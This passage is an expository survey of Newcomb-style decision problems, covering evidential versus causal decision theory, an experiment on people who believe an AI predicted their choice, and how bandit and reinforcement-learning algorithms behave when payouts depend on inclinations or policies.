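Comparing only agents with the same evidence supports Ahmed here. Among people who see the light on, those who buy the box average $3,000 and those who take it for free average $2,667. Among people who know that they will buy if they look, those who pay the fee lose less. Each of the evidentialist's choices does well by this standard, although the two together leave her worse off than the causal theorist.

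Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can dismiss Wells's example in this way. In the original Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer thinks the opaque box is probably full and the two-boxer thinks it is probably empty. If a difference in what agents expect of themselves makes it unfair to compare their winnings, then it is also unfair to compare the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers in the original problem.

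He also offers a game that avoids the difficulty. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and plays Up or Down. Demon sees her move but not the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what she would play on heads and what she would play on tails. If her move surprises him or tells him nothing about the coin, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
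|---|---|---|
| Heads, she plays Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she plays Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she plays Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she plays Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Up is plainly better, and Demon expects the agent to play it. If it lands tails and she plays Down, Demon has almost certainly foreseen this, so he guesses tails and she gets 44. If she plays Up on tails, he has almost certainly foreseen that she would play Up on either result, so he guesses at random and she averages 34. An evidentialist therefore plays Down on tails. But then playing Up on heads reveals the coin's result, so she gets only 40 when it lands heads and averages 42 overall.

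The theory in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* recommends Up on tails as well. Demon then learns nothing from the chooser's move, and all four payoffs for Up are equally likely, for an average of 127. The theories disagree only after the coin lands tails, and Weatherson argues that at that point every chooser has the same beliefs about what she would have done on heads.

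He doesn't take this to refute the evidential theory. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, evidentialists would earn more than followers of the other theory. Yet that payoff is available only on heads, where both theories recommend Up, so it doesn't affect what either recommends on tails. In his view, average winnings indicate which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. Theories based only on what is still possible don't address that question, so he thinks an evidentialist can't consistently appeal to average winnings.

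### Success as the standard

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) argues that decision theories should be judged by how well they serve the agents who adopt them, and that evidential decision theory falls short by this standard. Its success in Newcomb's problem does not generalize. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists and causal theorists alike take both boxes and usually find only $1,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million usually finds the million, so she can use the argument from higher winnings against both groups. The same happens in a bonus problem where the jackpot is visible and the technician is right 80% of the time about what each agent will do. Evidentialists average 30, like causal theorists, while agents who always pull arm 1 average 80.

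Greene compares decision theory with testing medicines. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it can't affect, and measures the result. If he varies the agent's act in Newcomb's problem, the prediction stays fixed and taking both boxes adds $1,000. If he varies the agent's decision theory, the experiment starts when she could first adopt a theory, which is normally before the prediction. Adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing usually causes the predictor to put the million in the box, whether it is opaque or transparent. Greene thinks this second experiment best explains why people want to take one box in both the opaque and transparent versions. They can accept its result without becoming evidentialists, because the experiment measures an ordinary causal effect.

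His standard also requires a theory to recommend smoking if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The decision theory the agent adopts does not affect whether she has the lesion, so a theory that tells her to abstain deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without any benefit.

Greene holds that a test of decision theories is fair only if the agents' beliefs match the real chances, they have unlimited powers of calculation, and their rewards do not depend directly on which theory they use. If a demon kills everybody who follows causal decision theory, that is no evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu medicine would be no evidence against the medicine. Newcomb's problem meets the third condition because the predictor responds to whether it expects the agent to one-box, whatever theory leads to that choice. Greene therefore rejects the complaint that the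 predictor is rewarding irrationality.

In the bonus problem, this standard, like functional decision theory, distinguishes a technician who works through the agent's reasoning from one who tests for a gene. But if the technician set the machines before the agent was born, the standard favours arm 2 whichever method he used, since no theory she could adopt would have affected the jackpot.

Greene finds no existing theory that fully meets the standard. Edward McClennen proposes that an agent stick to plans she has actually resolved to follow, but this doesn't help if she first hears of the prediction when the boxes are in front of her. Under cohesive decision theory, she should do what she would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. On a causal reading, that depends on the probability she would then have given to the prediction having already been made, and Greene doubts that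 this probability is well defined. On an evidential reading, the theory implies that she should not smoke. Functional decision theory might avoid these problems, but he leaves that open. He also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

The comparison with medicine clarifies the disagreement, but it doesn't show that a causal theorist has to compare theories instead of acts. She can agree that being a one-boxer would have made her richer and still ask what to do now that the boxes are full or empty. Greene accepts that someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts can hold this view, provided she admits that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

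### People who think an AI has predicted their choice

Most of this argument concerns imaginary agents, but Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, paid real people to play a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had put $3 in box B if it predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. They didn't say how reliable the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

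Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered online studies between February 2025 and March 2026, with 1,305 participants in all.

| | Participants | Design | Share choosing one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 200 | AI or random wheel fills box B | AI 41%, wheel 26% |
| Study 2 | 601 | AI or random generator, with or without prior interaction | AI 42% with and 45% without, random 15.3% in both |
| Study 3 | 303 | Imagined situations with prediction by AI, by human experts or by nobody | AI 26.7%, experts 36.6%, nobody 10.6% |
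| Study 4 | 201 | Five rounds with feedback, in which the AI always predicts one box or always predicts both | No clear trend with the first rule, a fall to 30.6% with the second |

In Study 2, participants had eight exchanges with an AI chatbot about their decision-making, but this interaction made no significant difference. Each participant in Study 3 considered a job interview, a mobile-data coupon and an application for freelance work, one under each of the three conditions. In the interview case, a company has made offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere, and the participant decides whether to accept another interview.

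Combining Studies 1 and 2, Naito and Shirado estimate that AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar (the number of people who took one box divided by the number who took both) by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Separately, the studies give odds ratios of about 2.0 and 4.3. The effect is clear, but the pooled interval understates the uncertainty about its size because the pooling method assumes that both studies measure the same underlying effect.

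Naito and Shirado also report that the shift towards one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with everybody taking both boxes. In the AI conditions of the first two studies, about 42.9% of participants took one box, and under the payoff rule each gave up $1. If the AI always predicts one-boxing, taking both boxes pays $4, so the average loss is 0.429/4, or 10.7%. If it always predicts two-boxing, taking both pays $1, and the loss is 42.9%.

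Under either rule, the contents of box B are fixed, so one-boxing always earns a dollar less than two-boxing would. If the predictor is right about 80% of each group, one-boxers average $2.40 and two-boxers $1.60. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor's reliability is above two thirds.

In Study 2, participants in the two AI groups estimated on average that the predictor would match their choice 62% to 63% of the time, which is slightly too low to favour one-boxing. One-boxers and two-boxers did not give significantly different estimates, so it is unlikely that most one-boxers were simply applying the evidential formula. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people see their choice as carrying out what they already expected to do, and therefore as tied to the prediction.

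In Study 4, participants could learn from experience. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, more and more of them took both boxes, which raised its apparent accuracy from 48.5% to 69.3%. Even so, twice as many took one box in the last round as in the random conditions of Study 2.

Naito and Shirado don't call one-boxing irrational, and the earnings participants lost by doing it wouldn't show that it was. An evidentialist who knew that the AI always made the same prediction would take both boxes, as a causal theorist would. For participants who didn't know this, the right choice under the evidential theory depends on how accurate they had reason to think the AI was. The causal theory recommends taking both boxes even if the AI is never wrong.

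## What learning algorithms do in these problems

A gambler in the Greedy Casino wins 45% of the time if she always goes against her inclination. The four standard bandit algorithms that Bareinboim and colleagues tried there work by trial and error, but they did not learn this strategy and won only about 30% of the time.

Suppose such a program decides which machine each gambler plays. It records each machine's wins and losses and mostly sends people to the one with the better record. The program has no information about the gambler, so its choice doesn't depend on whether she is drunk or which machine she was about to play. Each machine's recorded win rate therefore settles at 30%, the figure the state inspectors got.

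The inspectors assigned machines by chance, while the program assigns them according to its records. Both procedures make the pull independent of the hidden state, so both estimate the payout under do(x). Running the program for longer only makes the estimate of 0.30 more precise. For the program's own pulls, P(s | a) equals P(s), so the evidential and causal values are the same, and using either theory would not help a program that ignores the inclination.

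### Causal Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, one of the four algorithms, uses each machine's record of wins and losses to calculate how probable each possible win rate is. It then draws one win rate at random for each machine according to those probabilities and plays the machine with the higher draw. A machine with a short record could still have almost any win rate, so it sometimes gets the higher draw and is played again.

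Bareinboim and colleagues adapted this method to use the regret decision criterion, which picks the best machine for gamblers who share one's inclination. Their version, Causal Thompson Sampling, keeps a separate record for each pair of inclination and machine. It works like this:

1. Before the first pull, use the records from the casino floor to fill in how often gamblers win when they follow their inclinations. In the Greedy Casino, this is 0.15 for both machines.
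2. At each pull, note the gambler's inclination.
3. Compare the estimated win rate for following the inclination with the estimate for going against it.
4. Draw a possible win rate for each machine from the records of gamblers with this inclination. Multiply the draw for the machine with the lower estimate by 1 minus the difference between the two estimates.
5. Play the machine with the higher result, and add the win or loss to the record for that pair.

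Because of the first step, the program only has to learn what happens when gamblers go against their inclinations. The multiplication in step 4 makes it act sooner on what it has learned. Suppose the estimates are 0.15 for following the inclination and 0.45 for going against it, but the random draws are 0.40 and 0.30. Ordinary Thompson sampling would follow the inclination. Causal Thompson Sampling multiplies 0.40 by 0.70 to get 0.28, which is less than 0.30, so it goes against the inclination.

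Bareinboim and colleagues ran simulations of 1,000 trials each and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall compared with always playing the machine that was better given the gambler's drunkenness and the lights. Besides standard Thompson sampling, they tested a version that uses the inclination as extra information but starts with no data.

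| | Greedy Casino | Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In both casinos, the best possible play wins 450 times in 1,000 on average. A program that wins 300 times therefore has a regret of 150, which is almost exactly the regret of standard Thompson sampling in the Greedy Casino. In Paradoxical Switching, standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 83.56, which corresponds to playing machine 1 about a third of the time. It could have reduced its regret to 75 by always playing machine 2, which wins 37.5% of the time under random assignment. But machine 1 wins 35% of the time, and it takes many pulls to detect such a small difference.

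Single runs varied a lot, with standard deviations between 14 and 18, about as much as luck at the machines would produce by itself. The averages over 1,000 runs have standard errors of only about half a point, so the differences between the three methods are real, but the 0.94 is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Is this just a contextual bandit?

In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner sees some relevant facts before each pull and can choose an arm based on them. A reviewer of Bareinboim and colleagues' paper objected that if a player can observe her inclination before she pulls an arm, the casino is "just" a contextual bandit with the inclination as the context. The same reviewer asked why the rival method had no access to the floor records, since it should have done at least as well with them.

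The simulations give the objection some support. Adding the inclination as context reduced regret about nine tenths as much as Causal Thompson Sampling did. The rest of Causal Thompson Sampling's reduction came from the floor records and the weighting of the draws, so the last two rows of the table don't show that causal reasoning beats contextual reasoning when both have the same data.

In their reply, Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem by treating the intention as a context, and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed credit for distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, which earlier work on bandits had not done, and for using that distinction to give the algorithm a head start from observational data that is easy to collect. They added that with two arms, their kind of reasoner doesn't need a record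 of intentions, because the actions alone are enough.

This is a reasonable defence of the contribution, but not of the comparison. The floor records list machines and wins but not inclinations, so to use them, somebody has to realize that gamblers who play as they please are following their inclinations, and that they would win equally often if a program sent them to the same machine. A programmer who realizes this can give the same records to the contextual algorithm. A gambler can calculate the averages without anybody's recorded intentions, but she still has to notice her own intention when she plays.

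Another reviewer suggested an even simpler solution, which is to replace the two machines with an "intuition arm" and a "counter-intuition arm". An ordinary algorithm would quickly learn to pull the counter-intuition arm. This works in both casinos because each group of gamblers does better on the other machine, but it fails in the bonus problem. Suppose that half of the agents are inclined to each arm. As before, those inclined to arm 1 average 80 on arm 1 and 90 on arm 2, while those inclined to arm 2 average 20 on arm 1 and 30 on arm 2.

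Following the inclination yields (80 + 30)/2 = 55 on average, and going against it yields (90 + 20)/2 = 55, so a learner with only those two options has no reason to prefer either. An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores the inclination and learns to pull arm 2, which averages 60, compared with 50 for arm 1. A contextual algorithm also learns to pull arm 2 for both kinds of agent, but it has to learn four averages instead of two.

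The same reviewer worried about problems where the inclination is irrelevant to the payout. Keeping separate records for each inclination then wastes data by splitting observations that could be pooled. Bareinboim and colleagues answered that their appendix covers a wide range of payout tables, but conceded the reviewers' complaint that these are "toy" examples.

### More recent versions

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to other algorithms. The simplest chooses arms at random within each inclination for a fixed number of rounds, then plays the arm with the best record for the agent's current inclination. Another is based on the *upper confidence bound* method, which adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payout and plays the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms it has tried less often. The counterfactual version runs a separate copy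 for each inclination.

With K arms and T rounds, the cumulative regret of the counterfactual version is at most a constant times K√(T log T). This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. The separate copies make the bound √K times as large as it would be for a single copy, which is a modest increase when there are only two arms.

A learner that ignores the inclination can keep losing at the same rate forever. According to the book-length paper, every such learner loses at least 0.5 per round in some problem. The paper refers to the Greedy Casino for the construction, but the loss there is only 0.15 per round. A loss of 0.5 would require a harsher casino, where gamblers always lose if they follow their inclinations and always win if they don't.

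The paper also addresses the contextual-bandit objection. An ordinary context, such as the weather, is the same whether an agent acts freely or an experimenter assigns her action, but an intended action exists only if the agent can form an intention, and ordinary experiments discard it. This is a good reason to design experiments differently, but once the experimenter has interrupted the gambler and recorded her intention, the remaining learning problem is an ordinary contextual one.

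A gambler may change her mind several times, so the paper proposes recording her last intention before the pull. This works as long as gamblers keep forming intentions in the same way. If a gambler learns that the program always reverses her choice, she may start naming the machine she wants to avoid, in which case the earlier records no longer apply to her.

### Whose inclination is it?

Gamblers' inclinations are useful evidence because gamblers don't know why a machine attracts them. But when a program makes a tentative choice that it can override, its designer can log the inputs that produced the choice. If the program leaned towards the blinking machine when a camera showed a drunk gambler, for example, its logs would include both the drunkenness and the lights. With enough data, a learner that used the logs could do at least as well as one that used only the tentative choice, and better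 if the best machine depended on the reason for that choice.

So for many programs, the sensible response to this kind of confounding is to record the confounder. The program's inclination could still be useful if the logs were too large to learn from, since a tentative choice can summarize thousands of inputs. It could also help if the program copied decisions from people whose reasons nobody recorded.

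The objection matters less when the program is deciding whether to overrule a person. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a shop manager who intends either to reorder stock or not, where hidden factors influence both her intention and the outcome. With the paper's numbers, following her intention earns 0.1 per step on average and reversing it earns 0.9. A fully automatic system that looks only at the stock level doesn't use her intention. In simulations of a similar problem with ten steps per episode, a standard learning algorithm kept losing at a constant rate over 5,000 episodes, while the version that used intended actions did not.

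But the manager has to let the program overrule her. If she can ignore its advice, then whenever she does, the program gets no data on what would have happened had she followed it. As in medicine, the records of people who went against their inclinations may then stay empty or include only those who were easy to persuade.

*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) examines more generally which counterfactual actions an agent can carry out. Randomizing options among people with the same inclination provides data on what people inclined to one option would get from another, which researchers long assumed nobody could collect. Park and Lee extend the idea to actions that send different versions of the same information to different recipients.

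In one example, a physician and an AI tool both assess a hospital patient based on her description of her symptoms. A reporting interface could pass her own words to the physician and a standardized version to the tool. The hospital could then learn what happens when the physician and the tool respond to different descriptions, and choose the combination with the best results.

This isn't always possible. Suppose the physician sees only the tool's score and not the patient's words. The hospital can't make the physician respond as if the tool had received one description while the tool responds to another, because the tool would have to give two scores at once. Park and Lee prove that an action is feasible exactly when it never requires the same variable to respond to two different settings in this way.

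The extra actions can greatly increase the chance of winning. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a signal affects the payout both directly and through a chain of other variables. The best single setting of the signal wins about 24% of the time. Sending one value along the direct route and the opposite value along the chain wins 82% of the time according to the paper's equations, though its text gives 88%. To find such actions, the agent has to know the causal diagram but not the probabilities, whereas the gambler in the casino needed only her inclination and somebody's records.

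### Payouts that depend on the learner's policy

So far, the learner has had no influence on the hidden state. This changes if somebody studies the learner and sets the payouts accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its designers choose a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the experiment might well favour careful driving. But once people know that this type of car is always careful, they start to cut it off. The car then takes longer to arrive and loses some of the extra safety.

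A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In an ordinary decision process, the reward depends on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* as one in which the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the policy. With only one situation, this is a bandit problem where each arm's payout depends on how likely the learner is to pull each arm.

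The bonus problem can take this form. Let p be the probability that the program pulls arm 1. The technician can estimate p from the program's code or its past behaviour, but can't foresee how its random number generator will turn out on a particular round. If he supplies the jackpot of 100 with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, a program that always pulls arm 1 finds it 80% of the time, and one that always pulls arm 2 finds it 20% of the time, as in the original problem. The average payouts are:

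| Probability of pulling arm 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Average over the program's pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 0% | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Arm 2 pays 10 more than arm 1 under every policy, but both arms pay less the more often the program pulls arm 2. The best policy is to pull arm 1 every time.

### Why such learners settle only on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, which here means that every action the learner could take under the policy is a best action given that the learner follows it.

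To prove this, suppose that the learner's policy converges to some limit. The payouts then converge to those under the limiting policy, and if the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate. If some action pays δ less than the best one under the limiting policy, the learner's estimate for that action eventually stays at least δ/2 below its highest estimate. The probability that the learner takes such an action falls to zero, so the limiting policy never takes it.

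The argument requires that small changes in the policy change the payouts only slightly, and that the learner explores less and less but never stops. Standard methods such as Q-learning satisfy these requirements with suitable learning rates. Bell and colleagues also prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the payouts change smoothly with the policy.

In the bonus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always pull arm 2. If a value-based learner converges, it therefore ends up earning 30 per round, although another policy would have earned 80.

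Arm 1 can look better than arm 2 in a learner's records for a while. Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 with probability 90% for 100 rounds and then with probability 10% for another 100. Arm 1 pays 74 on average in the first stretch and arm 2 pays 84. In the second, they pay 26 and 36. The learner makes most of its pulls of arm 1 in the first stretch, when both arms pay more, and most of its pulls of arm 2 in the second, so over all 200 rounds arm 1 averages 69.2 and arm 2 only 40.8. A learner that compares these averages will go back to arm 1. If it then pulls arm 1 nearly every time, its occasional pulls of arm 2 pay about 90 on average, and arm 2's overall average eventually overtakes arm 1's.

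A program that stops exploring can avoid this. Bell and colleagues show that without continued exploration, the theorem requires only that all the actions a policy takes are equally good. A policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. So a program that stops trying arm 2 after a few low payouts can pull arm 1 forever and collect 80 per round. It does better than a more thorough learner because it never learns that arm 2 now pays 90.

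A problem can have more than one ratifiable policy. In a game that Bell and colleagues describe, a learner plays against an opponent who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that starts with *b* can keep choosing it and earn half of what it would earn by always choosing *a*, much as an agent in the sure-payout problem can persuade herself to choose the sure arm.

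### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, if Death can't foresee how a random choice will turn out, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated payout except for a small and shrinking fraction of the time. It never divides its choices evenly between two actions, so it can't settle on this policy. If it favours Damascus, it keeps dying there until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, and then the same thing happens in Aleppo.

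A *softmax* learner gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates, so it can randomize between them. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus where an agent who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. The best and only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In their simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

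A learner that reduces its randomness slowly may still never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one third. When the learner is close to that policy, the action it slightly favours tends to pay slightly more, which pushes the policy away again. They prove that in this problem, with probability 1, a softmax learner with falling randomness never settles.

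Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The ε-greedy learners cycled through the actions in longer and longer cycles, so even the overall share of rounds spent on each action didn't seem to settle. The researchers could not prove that this continues forever.

### When payouts follow each actual choice

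Now suppose that the technician predicts each pull, including the random number generator's output, with 80% accuracy. Whatever the program's policy, rounds in which it pulls arm 1 then pay 80 on average, and rounds in which it pulls arm 2 pay 30. These averages are the evidential expected utilities of the two arms. The same learning algorithm that previously ended up with arm 2 now learns to pull arm 1.

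Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. For the learner, such a problem is an ordinary decision process, because the reward depends only on the action. They chose the version where the reward also depends on the agent's action probabilities because they think it is more realistic for AI systems. Somebody who has a program's source code can work out its probabilities, but may not be able to foresee each random choice.

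The technician might also combine the two methods. Suppose he foresees the actual pull in a fraction g of rounds, still with 80% accuracy, and goes by the policy in the others. Arm 1 then averages 50 more than arm 2 in the first kind of round and 10 less in the second. Overall, arm 1 averages 50g − 10(1 − g) = 60g − 10 more than arm 2, so the program learns to pull arm 1 if g is more than one sixth.

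The learner compares the payouts of its actions without assuming either evidential or causal decision theory. Those payouts include the correlation with the jackpot only if the correlation persists when the learner experiments. If the technician goes by the policy, randomizing between the arms breaks the link between the jackpot and the particular pull, just as the inspectors' random assignment did in the casino. The link remains if he foresees each pull.

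A learner can also evaluate whole policies. It might always pull arm 1 for a long stretch, then always pull arm 2 for another, and compare its total winnings. In the version where payouts depend on the policy, the first stretch would pay 80 per round and the second 30, so the learner would choose arm 1. Bell and colleagues report earlier results showing that learners that assign values to policies converge to the one with the highest evidential expected utility. They mention this approach as a possible way to avoid the failures of value-based learning, but say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

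### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates policies in this way. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents who can't assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, without saying how likely each one is. It calculates what each policy would earn under the least favourable distribution in the set and chooses the policy with the highest result.

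For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. These are the payouts of the bonus problem divided by ten. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

so a perfect predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 just tosses a coin. The average payout of a policy is

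10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) − 1 to this average. The agent should therefore always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if α is below 0.55. This is the same threshold as in the bonus problem. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned what the formula predicts.

A value-based learner would do worse here, since taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking one under every policy. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because it compares policies and accounts for how the prediction depends on each.

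Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payouts and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. Caution also made no difference, because the worst case is the same as the average case when the agent knows all the probabilities. Any agent that used the formula to compare policies would therefore make the same choices. The experiment shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that infra-Bayesian methods help an agent discover that somebody is predicting it.

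Aryal and colleagues claim in their abstract that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents". It does outperform a causal agent, which would take both boxes, but they accept that an evidential agent would also take one box. They say that the evidential agent does so for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but they didn't test one on such a problem.

The worst-case rule would matter if the agent didn't know how accurate the predictor was. Suppose she knows only that r in the bonus problem is between 0.3 and 0.6, and that the technician responds to her policy as the predictor does here. Always pulling arm 1 could pay as little as 30 on average, and always pulling arm 2 as little as 50. If she pulls each arm half of the time, the jackpot is there half of the time whatever r is, and she averages 55. An infra-Bayesian agent would therefore toss a fair coin to choose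 an arm. An agent who assigned probabilities to the possible values of r would instead settle on one arm, unless both had the same expected payout.

This kind of caution can increase regret when risky worlds are rare, as another experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows. They used two arms that win 70% and 30% of the time, and in some "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret in risky worlds was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a conventional agent that wrongly assigned them a probability of 1%. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the conventional agent assigned the correct probability, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 and the conventional agent's was 0.4.
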